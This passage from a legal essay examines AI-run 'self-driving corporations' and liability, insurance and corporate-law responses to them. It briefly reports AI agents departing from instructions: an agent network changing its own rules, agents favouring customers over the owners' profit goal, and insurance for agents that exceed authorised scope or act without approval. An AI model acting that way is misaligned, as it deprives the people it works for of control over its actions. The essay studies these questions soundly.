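The same assumption shapes Armour and Eidenmüller's definition of algorithmic failure as an unlawful act, triggered by an algorithm, that causes physical or financial harm. They accept that such failures can never be ruled out, because even an algorithm with a good goal can make "mistakes in individual decisions" (page 110). An algorithm with a lasting tendency to pursue a different goal would make many such decisions, and correcting them one at a time would not remove the tendency.

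The definition leaves out lawful harm. If a factory adopts a profitable process that damages its neighbours' health and no law forbids it, this does not count as an algorithmic failure. Under the standard account of corporate law, it is up to legislators to close this gap. But an algorithm that searches thoroughly for profit may find harmful practices that no legislator has thought of, and may find them faster than legislators can respond. Armour and Eidenmüller's liability rule does not cover such practices, although they touch on the problem when they worry that dashboard myopia hides the external effects of company policy, and they would also restrict the goals that an algorithm may pursue.

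Harm that an AI does to its own company also mostly falls outside the definition. On page 92 Armour and Eidenmüller list investors among those whom the law must protect from algorithmic failure, but on pages 110 and 111 they name only business partners and third parties. Even the version that includes investors covers only unlawful acts, so it excludes much of the conduct that fiduciary duties exist to prevent. A human director who overpays a supplier because he likes the owner breaches a fiduciary duty. Software that habitually overpays the same supplier owes no such duty under present law, so its conduct may be lawful, although the shareholders lose just as much.

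### AI agents in late 2026

The technology has changed faster than Armour and Eidenmüller expected. They thought that supervised learning would dominate business AI for the foreseeable future. They thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, could be used only where someone could specify every payoff clearly, as in Go. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the 2026 model of that name to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model operates a computer to fill in forms, update customer records and test software. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

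Armour and Eidenmüller also cited a survey in which experts put artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every dimension of intelligence, between a decade and two centuries away. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He used a lower standard, that AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. The model still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, but Mollick thought the video it made from a single open-ended request, with no feedback, was at the level of a human expert.

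Armour and Eidenmüller's main reason for keeping people at the top was that strategic decisions are too rare for AI to learn from. That reason doesn't apply to a system that can take on an unfamiliar task without a labelled dataset. Their case for independent directors is also weaker now. They thought outsiders could supervise AI because it would answer general questions, but AI agents can now work on questions peculiar to one firm.

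The premise about competition depends on whether AI manages better than people. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had AI agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each agent started with $1 million and no customers, and was scored on its cash at the end. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers, but had to infer customers' opinions from sales records and social media. Only three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ended with more than $1 million in their best runs, and most of the others often went bankrupt. None matched a simple program that followed fixed rules. The agents had the kind of measurable goal that Armour and Eidenmüller had in mind, so the results mainly reflect a lack of skill.

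Newer models have since appeared, but they still fall short at some professional work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the October results, in which the leading models averaged 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard.

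Results from real companies are also mixed. The startup Skyfall AI has bought three small digital businesses and put a network of AI agents called Steve in charge of them. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's revenue is 3 per cent lower than at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Skyfall's businesses therefore fall between the essay's two stages, because AI manages them but a person does part of a board's work.

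The prediction that narrow businesses would come first has held up well. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and followed it with a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that co-founder Lukas Petersson said the vending machine still worked best. The café's AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison (2026).

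Armour and Eidenmüller expected narrow companies because they expected narrow AI. The agents of 2026 are general-purpose, but they still do best with a simple business. Andon Labs has also kept humans in the legal structure. It says its agents make the decisions, but Lichtenberg notes that Andon Labs itself employs the two people who work in the San Francisco shop.

Some lawmakers are trying to create the legal form that the argument depends on. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents on 29 May 2026.

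The premise that an algorithm optimises a given goal function has become harder to defend. The bank in the earlier example chooses what its lending software should predict and can measure how accurate the predictions are. A company that uses an AI agent usually gets a model trained by another firm, with tendencies the company did not choose, and gives it instructions in ordinary language. Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. The goal such an agent pursues depends on the developer's training as well as the user's instructions.

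Instructions in ordinary language also affect the prediction about goal-setting. A German company could simply tell an agent to act in the company's best interests. The agent would then have as much room for interpretation as a human board has now, and nobody would need to decide what a job is worth. The public debate about precise corporate goals might never take place. Discretion, which gave rise to agency problems when managers held it, would pass from directors to software.

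The essay usually imagines one algorithm controlling a company, but an AI workforce may consist of many agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites a claim by Kimi K2.5's developer that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Armour and Eidenmüller had expected AI to lower both coordination costs and agency costs within firms. Stanciuc reports that at one of Skyfall's businesses, two agents kept passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes.

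## Their proposals for protecting outsiders, and the law since

A self-driving corporation has no directors to sue and may have little money. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore looked for other ways to make such a company careful and to compensate the people it injures. They would require it to keep to permitted goals, to pay for harm even when nobody was careless, and to carry insurance. They also considered making its shareholders pay as an alternative to insurance. Legislators have since tightened some liability rules, but many insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

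### A corridor of permitted goals

In many countries, anyone who meets fixed legal conditions has a right to form a company. Armour and Eidenmüller wanted to keep that right. If a registrar could admit only "socially acceptable" algorithmic companies, founders could not predict the decision, and some risky but worthwhile businesses would never start.

They would instead add one condition to the list. The law would set out a "corridor" of permissible corporate objectives and goal functions, and founders would declare at registration that their company conforms to it. The company would have to stay within the corridor for as long as it existed, and if it left it, the authorities would have to wind it up and strike it off the register.

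A legislature might, for instance, forbid a company that runs a nuclear power plant from maximising next year's share price. The essay does not list permitted goals, however, and leaves open who would check the declarations. An inspector could at least read the goal function of the kind of software the authors had in mind, but a company that uses an AI agent in 2026 may have only a page of instructions to show. According to a footnote, the corridor applies to what the algorithm pursues. But founders can only declare what they asked for, and the agent may pursue something else even if their declaration is honest. The corridor therefore depends heavily on the fidelity assumption.

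Winding up is also a poor penalty because, although it may stop the harm, it adds nothing to the money available for victims. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman observed that firms often dissolve before people with slow-developing injuries can sue. American states commonly let claimants pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after dissolution. A founder who expected such claims might not mind an order to dissolve.

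### Strict liability for the company

The corridor cannot prevent every algorithmic failure, so Armour and Eidenmüller also favoured strict liability, under which the company pays for such a failure however careful it was. Under the usual alternative, negligence, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Armour and Eidenmüller expected that this would leave many victims without compensation and that courts would find it very hard to decide how much care was enough.

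Negligence law also does little to stop a company from doing too much of something dangerous. Suppose a taxi earns its owner 6,000 a year after all costs, including every sensible precaution, but causes an average of 10,000 a year in damage to other people. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing and keeps the taxi on the road. Under strict liability, a company able to pay for the damage would lose 4,000 a year and withdraw the taxi.

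Armour and Eidenmüller acknowledged that strict liability discourages companies from innovating, and they left it to each country to decide how much innovation to give up. Their rule may also be less strict than it sounds, because it covers only unlawful acts and each country determines what is unlawful. If a country's courts call an accident unlawful only when someone took too little care, victims will still have to prove carelessness.

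Armour and Eidenmüller would hold the company liable, rather than the firm that sold it the AI, because they considered the company the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. The company decides which algorithms to use and how they interact, and it takes the profit. They rejected vendor liability, which Martin Petrin had proposed, partly because it would require courts to override the limits on liability in the vendor's contract with the company.

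In a footnote, though, they say that for self-driving cars the least-cost avoider is the manufacturer. Their taxi company could therefore be the least-cost avoider in some accidents but not others. If the car's vision software fails in heavy rain, the manufacturer could probably have prevented the accident more cheaply. If the company's scheduling algorithm sends the car out with worn brakes to earn another fare, the company could have prevented it more cheaply.

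An AI agent is often more like the car. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, which has a dangerous flaw. The developer could fix it once for 1 million, whereas separate tests and safeguards at 10,000 per company would cost 10 million. Making the companies liable can still lead to the cheaper solution, because they will pay the developer more for a safer model, but only if they expect to pay for the harm themselves.

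### A company with too little to lose

Strict liability does not make a company careful if the company cannot pay for the harm it causes, as in the earlier taxi sensor example. A second example uses invented figures to test the remedies. A subsidiary owns one taxi and has assets of 100,000. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that causes 5,000,000 of harm. A precaution that costs 8,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent.

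Yearly saving to society: (0.01 − 0.002) × 5,000,000 = 40,000

Yearly saving to the company: (0.01 − 0.002) × 100,000 = 800

The company therefore skips a precaution whose benefit to society is five times its price. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would save its whole expected liability of 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, which is still far less than the precaution's price.

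The table compares the possible remedies, assuming that insurers charge exactly the claims they expect to pay.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the owners each year | Do they pay 8,000 for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 800 | No |
| Negligence alone | 1,000 | No |
| Strict liability and 500,000 of risk-rated insurance | 4,800 | No |
| Strict liability and 1,000,000 of risk-rated insurance | 8,800 | Yes |
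| Strict liability and full insurance, risk-rated | 40,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability and full insurance, same premium for everyone | 0 | No |
| Strict liability and a solvent parent that must pay the rest | 40,000 | Yes |

A legislator could also require the company to hold more capital. In this example, the precaution becomes worthwhile once the company has more than 1,000,000 to lose, ten times what it has. Armour and Eidenmüller rejected very high minimum capital because it would keep new businesses and technology out of the market. They also doubted that the capital would be there when victims needed it, since a company in trouble may already have lost it.

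They also did not expect much from veil-piercing, the doctrine that lets courts make shareholders pay when they have abused the corporate form. A New York case about taxis with human drivers supports their view. Verstein recounts in *Incorporating Responsibility* that a negligently driven taxi severely injured John Walkovszky. The taxi's owners had divided their fleet of twenty among ten companies and paid the income out to investors. In 1966 the court refused to make the principal shareholder pay, because the law allows people to incorporate a business precisely to escape personal liability. A group that did the same with self-driving taxis would have a good chance of the same result.

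### Compulsory insurance

Armour and Eidenmüller thought it more realistic to require self-driving corporations to buy liability insurance. The law would set a minimum amount of cover, which might vary with the line of business, and a registrar could refuse to register any company without proof of it. Insurers would set the price, and Armour and Eidenmüller expected them to judge a company's risk better than a government agency could and to charge safer companies less.

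In the taxi example, full insurance cover costs 50,000 a year without the precaution and 10,000 with it. Spending 8,000 on the precaution saves the company 40,000 in premiums, so the company acts as though it could pay for the accident itself.

The company would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would be paying 50,000 to cover an expected loss of only 1,000. Hansmann and Kraakman found signs that firms chose too little cover. In 1990 an underwriter at Aetna told them that Aetna's standard business policies were split about equally among limits of roughly $300,000, $500,000 and $1 million per accident. Only about 2.5 per cent of the firms carried additional cover of $5 million or more.

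The legal minimum, however, has to be high enough to make the company take the precaution. With 500,000 of cover, the precaution reduces the premium by 4,000 and the risk to the company's own assets by 800, so the company still skips it. With 1,000,000 of cover, the company saves 8,800 and takes the precaution. But if the accident happens anyway, the victims still bear most of the loss, 3,900,000, even after taking everything the company owns.

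The premium must also depend on what the company does. If the insurer charges everyone the same and pays the whole loss, the taxi company gains nothing from the precaution and is even less careful than it was without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers told Hansmann and Kraakman that they could control it by inspecting their customers and raising premiums after claims.

Hansmann and Kraakman nevertheless doubted that regulators could choose the right minimum. Regulators would need detailed knowledge of every industry, and new technology could quickly make their figures obsolete. At best, the minimum would suit the smallest and safest firms in each industry. The taxis in cases like Walkovszky's always carried the insurance that the state required, but it typically covered only a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident. Varying the minimum by line of business,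 as Armour and Eidenmüller suggest, would help, although two companies in the same business may use very different AI.

The American hazardous waste industry is a more encouraging example. In the 1970s it consisted of many small firms with little capital. A 1976 law required them to hold minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law extended liability to owners and operators, which courts sometimes interpreted to include parent companies, customers and lenders. The industry then came to consist of fewer, larger and better-funded firms. Hansmann and Kraakman credited the combination of the two laws, and this evidence does not show how much insurance alone would have achieved.

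### Making the shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman wanted to abolish limited liability for torts in every company. Shareholders would pay whatever damages the company could not, each in proportion to the shares they held. Lenders and others with contracts could still claim only against the company, because they can negotiate for better protection.

They illustrated the rule with a hotel company. A wealthy investor owns 5 per cent of it, and two people with no money own the rest. A fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under their pro rata rule, the investor owes 5 per cent of that shortfall, or $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule for partners, the investor could owe all $200 million.

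Joint and several liability would give victims more, but shareholders would then have to worry about how rich their fellow shareholders were. This concern was one of Easterbrook and Fischel's reasons for defending limited liability. Under the pro rata rule, what a shareholder owes does not depend on anyone else's wealth, so a share is worth much the same to every buyer and the stock market can continue to work.

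Critics also thought that collecting from thousands of shareholders would cost too much. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that bankruptcy trustees already collect from thousands of debtors, and that institutions and wealthy people own most shares. They also argued that most individual bills would be bearable, because damages were unlikely to exceed about five times a listed company's value. At that level, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe about $25,000.

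Shareholders might try to sell as soon as they hear of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore impose liability on whoever holds shares when victims file their claims, or when the managers learn that claims are very likely, if that happens first.

The rule works well for a taxi subsidiary with one rich parent. If the parent has to pay the 4,900,000 that the subsidiary cannot, the precaution saves the group the full 40,000. But the parent could sell 95 per cent of the shares to people with no assets. It would then owe only 5 per cent of the excess, and the precaution would save the owners a combined 800 + 0.05 × 39,200 = 2,760, so they would skip it again.

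Armour and Eidenmüller found the case for pro rata liability convincing, but wrote only that it "should at least be considered", because limited liability helps companies raise money for risky innovation, including in AI. They also feared that founders would hide behind chains of foreign companies, leaving victims unable to find a shareholder who could pay. Bayern's memberless company would have no shareholders at all. Insurance avoids both problems because the insurer owes the money no matter who owns the company.

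Another weakness of insurance and shareholder liability is that owners could avoid them if they applied only to self-driving corporations. Hansmann and Kraakman opposed removing limited liability for only some companies, because owners would rearrange their businesses to fall just outside the rule. If the rule covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, for example, parents would sell 5 per cent of the shares to someone else. Armour and Eidenmüller designed their rules for companies without human directors, so a founder could escape them by appointing one of LoPucki's nominee directors, who signs whatever the software decides. To prevent this, a court would have to examine who actually makes a company's decisions, which is much harder than reading a list of directors.

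### New liability rules in Europe and California

Legislators have not enacted the package the essay proposed. The European Parliament came close in October 2020, when it recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission did not propose this as a law.

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If defective software injures someone, its manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. Victims must still prove the defect and that it caused their injury. If the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to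 rebut the presumption.

The Directive therefore places strict liability mainly on the AI's developer, whereas Armour and Eidenmüller wanted it on the company that uses the AI. This may help someone injured by a taxi company with few assets, because the manufacturer of the car or its software will often have more money. But the Directive covers fewer kinds of harm than the essay's definition of algorithmic failure. Individuals can recover compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses, so borrowers cheated by an AI-run lender will have to rely on other law.

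The Directive also keeps a defence that Armour and Eidenmüller had warned against. The previous directive, of 1985, let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. They thought this turned strict liability into negligence in practice. The new Directive lets member states remove the defence under certain conditions. The defence could matter a great deal for AI whose developers don't fully understand why it behaves as it does.

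A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim suing the company that used an AI, rather than the AI's manufacturer, therefore still depends largely on national law.

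California passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm (California Civil Code, section 1714.46).

Legislators were mostly acting preemptively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, mentions no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. In its example of a failed attempt, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

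AB 316 does not impose strict liability. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee points out. The California Civil Code also lets a defendant dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. A company whose AI agent did something nobody told it to do would probably argue that it could not have foreseen this, which AB 316 allows. The law also does not help plaintiffs collect from a company that has lost its case and cannot pay.

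The European and Californian rules apply to companies whether or not they have human directors, and neither rule is part of corporate law. So far, legislators have followed the standard account, in which general rules, rather than corporate law, protect outsiders.

### Insurers back away from AI

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid AI-related claims under their ordinary terms. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American liability policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Their definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code, so it would include most current AI agents.

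One of the clauses removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability cover. Another applies to injury and damage from products and completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Motor insurance is separate, so a taxi company's usual cover for road accidents need not change. The clauses are a greater concern for a company that lets an AI agent run a warehouse or give customers safety advice.

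The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked for them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But a lawyer told Jergler in July that nobody yet knew how insurers would use the clauses. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September, which leaves customers unsure whether a claim would succeed. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

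Insurers are understandably cautious because they have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and one mistake can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

The same can happen across companies that use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for 1 million each, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim each year. The insurer pays 10 million a year on average. If the companies' accidents are independent, it will very rarely have more than 20 claims, so 20 million is nearly always enough. If all the companies use one model and fail together, the average is still 10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes 1 billion in the other. With 20 million in hand, it could pay victims only 2 per cent of what it owed, so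 it would be judgment-proof too.

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers cases in which an agent exceeds its authorised scope or acts without required approval, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). These are failures to follow instructions, which the essay largely assumed would not happen. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators do not approve its terms and that no state guarantee fund pays if the insurer fails. A legislature that made insurance compulsory would have to decide whether such a policy meets the requirement.

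Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer could base its premiums on what the agents do, as Armour and Eidenmüller's proposal requires. It would also take over part of a board's work, and could lose its own money if it missed something.

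If legislators made insurance compulsory now, these few specialists would largely decide which AI-run companies could exist. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that for many American businesses an activity without insurance is already effectively forbidden. Hansmann and Kraakman would not always regret this, because a firm that can find neither insurers nor investors willing to bear its risks may do more harm than good. But an insurer may also refuse a fairly safe company because it has no data showing that the company is safe. In the market of late 2026, compulsory insurance would probably be a significant barrier for many companies, although Armour and Eidenmüller wrote that it "should not constitute a significant market entry barrier".

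## Replies from corporate law scholars, 2019 to 2025

Armour and Eidenmüller wanted lawmakers to concentrate on protecting people outside the company because they expected conflict between managers and shareholders to matter less. Some other corporate lawyers argued that people would still fight over a company after software had taken over its decisions. Others doubted that legislators would stand up to companies for long enough to protect outsiders. Almost all of these critics assumed that the software would follow its instructions.

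### Whoever controls the software

Enriques and Zetzsche (2019) replied to Armour and Eidenmüller's essay two months before it appeared. Their paper, *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, cited the unpublished manuscript and called self-driving corporations "an arguably fringe phenomenon". They mainly criticized scholars who expected technology to do away with boards altogether. The finance professor David Yermack, for example, thought investors might one day follow a company's transactions in real time and draw up its accounts themselves. Assaf Hamdani and colleagues suggested that algorithms might eventually make better governance decisions than people, partly because algorithms have no "side interests".

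In the final draft of their article, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) describe the tech nirvana fallacy as the habit of comparing supposedly perfect machines with failure-prone humans. They use the term CorpTech for AI and other technology that companies use to govern themselves. Chiu and Lim (2021) adopt the term in *Technology vs Ideology* for AI and distributed ledgers, which are databases that many computers keep jointly.

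Enriques and Zetzsche focus on the people who choose the software rather than on whether the software itself is disloyal. They argue that these people have interests and that a supplier knows who they are. In most companies the head of technology reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, so a supplier that wants the contract will design a product that executives like.

Suppose an executive owns 1 per cent of her company and has to choose between two programs for setting budgets and pay. The first would raise the company's value by 10 million. The second would raise it by 6 million, after paying her an extra 200,000.

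Her gain from the first program: 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000

Her gain from the second program: 0.01 × 6,000,000 + 200,000 = 260,000

She buys the second, and the company forgoes 4 million. Either program would have carried out its task as its designers intended. The shareholders can therefore suffer a residual loss even though the fidelity assumption is true of the software.

The same reasoning applies to the information a board receives. Enriques and Zetzsche begin with the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened about 3.5 million accounts without the customers' knowledge. The scandal had cost the bank more than $4.5 billion by the time they wrote. Monitoring software might have caught the fraud, but only with data from the sales operations where it began, and executives usually control which data such software receives. Experienced directors know that a chief executive's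 report may be selective. Enriques and Zetzsche fear that the same directors will trust a report from a supposedly objective machine, and so let the executives control them without suspecting it.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition between suppliers would solve this, even though a supplier could make its name by selling software that serves shareholders. A few firms tend to dominate software markets. A reputation for serving shareholders is also most valuable when every customer gets the same product, but software tailored to one company depends on what its managers tell the developers. Outsiders have no accepted coding standards for judging the result. Some audit firms colluded with managers even though they had more to lose from a bad reputation than software suppliers do.

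### How far they disagree with the essay

Much of this was already in the essay. Armour and Eidenmüller had pointed out that people choose, train and test a company's software, citing the Enriques and Zetzsche draft. In 2018 Armour, Enriques and two colleagues had written that the incentives of those who design a firm's monitoring systems would probably matter even more in future. So while people still run the company, the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Armour and Eidenmüller thought total agency costs might stay the same, while Enriques and Zetzsche warned that overconfidence in the technology could raise them for a time.

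Both pairs also want a board committee to oversee the company's technology. Enriques and Zetzsche would add a requirement that companies disclose how they govern it, but they argue against regulating the technology itself.

They do disagree about how much the software differs from one firm to the next. Armour and Eidenmüller's case for independent directors assumed that firms face mostly the same questions. Enriques and Zetzsche thought that most governance software is valuable because it is tailored to the firm. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, also wants directors who know the particular business. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he complains that governance rules have "fetishized independence over industry expertise". He would have a bank's directors look at its lending software as a loan officer sees it, and then as a customer does.

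The general-purpose models of 2026 partly support each side. Thousands of companies can use the same model, as Armour and Eidenmüller would have expected. But each company decides what to tell the model, which records it may read and which of its actions need approval. A director who does not know the business will find it hard to judge those decisions, which are also the ones an executive can most easily shape to her own advantage.

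Enriques and Zetzsche say that conflicts of interest will persist for as long as people have influence over the firm, though they allow that technology may in the distant future control managers better than people can. Armour and Eidenmüller's second stage, in which no human directors or managers remain, lies in that distant future, so the two papers do not strictly contradict each other. But the essay's conclusion requires that nobody with interests of their own can choose the software or change its goal, and removing the board does not ensure this.

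A company with a single owner has no such problem, because the owner sets the goal and bears the consequences. In a self-driving subsidiary, the parent's executives set the goal, so the conflict arises at the parent instead, as Armour and Eidenmüller accept. A listed company without a board is the hard case, because its shareholders would have to set the goal themselves. Enriques and Zetzsche explain why many of them would not bother, however easy voting became.

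Suppose ten index funds, which hold the whole market, each own 10 per cent of a self-driving corporation. One fund could spend 200,000 to work out which time horizon the company's software should use, and so raise the company's value by 1 million. The fund's stake would gain 100,000, half of what it spent, and each of its nine competitors would gain the same amount without spending anything. Index funds compete mainly on low fees, so none of them does this research. Whoever drafts the proposal then chooses the goal, much as the managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad picked the committee that elected the board.

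Shareholders also want different things, and directors spend a good deal of time finding out what each group would accept. Enriques and Zetzsche observe that in such disputes people start by demanding the maximum and hide their motives, which leaves software with little reliable data. Armour and Eidenmüller could answer that the law might settle this by prescribing one goal for every company. That would end arguments about the goal's content, but someone would still need the power to revise the goal function when a company's circumstances change. Part of a board's job is also to fill gaps in the arrangements between a company and its participants. Enriques and Zetzsche hold that these gaps are deliberate, because nobody can foresee everything and rigid rules would constrain the company.

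Some of their other arguments have become less convincing. They thought software could not replace directors because it learns from the past, has no grasp of ethics and cannot manage a delicate negotiation. Their example of progress in social skills was Google's assistant, which could book a barber's appointment. By late 2026, AI agents deal with customers and run small businesses, though not always well. The argument about control remains more convincing because it never depended on software being weak, and a more capable program will more effectively serve whoever controls it.

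### Directors, managers and vendors

Martin Petrin accepted the forecast that Enriques and Zetzsche resisted. Software already suggested expert decisions, and he did not think the step from suggesting decisions to making them was insurmountable. In a thought experiment in *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2020), he therefore assumed that the next generation of AI could manage a business, and asked what this would mean for the structure of management, managers' liability and the purpose of the company.

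On that assumption, the board and the managers below it could merge into one function. A program that did both jobs would approve its own proposals. Armour and Eidenmüller could reply that company law separates the two jobs to catch disloyal managers, and that a program with no interests of its own does not need watching. But directors also catch honest mistakes, and according to the essay, even faithful software will make those. A legislature could require a second program to check the first, as long as the two did not share the same faults, but Enriques and Zetzsche would ask who would choose the second program.

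Petrin suggested that if no human managers remain, victims might sue the software's vendor instead. Armour and Eidenmüller objected, in part because this would override the vendor's contract with its customer.

The argument from the contract is weak when the victim is a stranger. A clause that caps what a vendor owes the taxi company does not normally bind a pedestrian whom the taxi hits, since the pedestrian never signed it. A court could make the vendor pay the pedestrian and still apply the clause to claims between the two companies. The vendor might then raise its price or require the taxi company to reimburse it, and either would pass some of the cost to the software's user. Armour and Eidenmüller's remaining argument is that the user is the least-cost avoider, which is weakest for a flaw in a widely used model.

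### Whether technology can settle what companies are for

Petrin agreed with Armour and Eidenmüller that AI would force companies to be clearer about their purpose. He expected AI to need "clearly defined goals and outcomes" to work autonomously. Bruner (2020), in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation*, cites both predictions together in a footnote and adds a point that neither makes, that the need for a clear goal is not a reason to prefer any particular goal.

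Bruner, an American law professor, examines the common expectations that distributed ledgers will draw shareholders into running companies by making voting and share trading cheaper, and that AI will leave human managers with less to decide. He finds both outcomes plausible but thinks the effects will depend on how people choose to develop and use the technology. He considers much of the discussion implicitly libertarian and says it overlooks these choices. He argues that lawmakers can make them well only if they have a view of what companies are for, which has to come from outside the technology.

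The earlier example of the plant closure illustrates why. Better data could show how long the dismissed workers would be unemployed and how much tax revenue the town would lose, but no data can show how much profit the owners ought to give up for their sake. Someone has to argue for a figure, and people who disagree about what companies are for will propose different ones.

Armour and Eidenmüller could accept nearly all of this. They never claimed that technology would choose the goal, and they predicted a long public argument about it. But setting the width of their corridor of permitted goals requires a theory of corporate purpose, which they do not offer.

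Bruner's emphasis on choice also bears on their forecast that competition will force companies to operate without people at the top. Legislatures set the rules under which companies compete. If every company had to keep a board of people who actually made the decisions, none would lose business to a rival without one. The pressure would have to come from places with looser rules, so whether automation is inevitable depends partly on whether governments can act together.

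### AI managers outside the corporation

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, proposes to allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, which in America means partnerships and LLCs. He takes this dividing line from existing law, which requires a corporation's directors to be human but lets a company manage an LLC or act as a partner. He thinks this is a good compromise because corporations have always been the more consequential businesses and could do more harm to society. In his view, people should continue to run corporations while AI is tried out elsewhere.

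Armour and Eidenmüller had used the same inconsistency as an argument against the rule that directors must be human. Rhee considers it useful because it allows experiments without changing the law of corporations. His distinction between LLCs and corporations is also easy for a registrar to apply, which would suit Armour and Eidenmüller's wish to keep discretion out of registration.

Rhee's line is less good at separating dangerous firms from safe ones. A large group could easily put Armour and Eidenmüller's self-driving taxi in an LLC. If the LLC could not pay for an accident, the victims would be no better off than if a corporation had owned the taxi. Legal form does matter among the forms Rhee would permit, because partners in a general partnership owe its debts and members of an LLC do not. Bruner points out that the general partnership is in effect the default form in Britain, America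 and Germany when people do business together. What matters to a victim is therefore whether a firm's owners have limited liability, but Rhee's proposal distinguishes firms by whether they are corporations.

Rhee seems aware of this, because he attaches conditions, including federal registration and reporting, capital requirements in return for limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager. Armour and Eidenmüller, who had little faith in capital requirements, would probably ask him to add compulsory insurance.

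Rhee's proposal protects investors better than it protects outsiders. It would keep human directors in listed corporations, where thousands of scattered shareholders find it hardest to supervise those in charge. Private firms usually have fewer owners, who can watch an AI manager more closely or refuse to invest. That is a respectable reason to treat listed and private firms differently, although Rhee's stated reason is the harm corporations could do to society.

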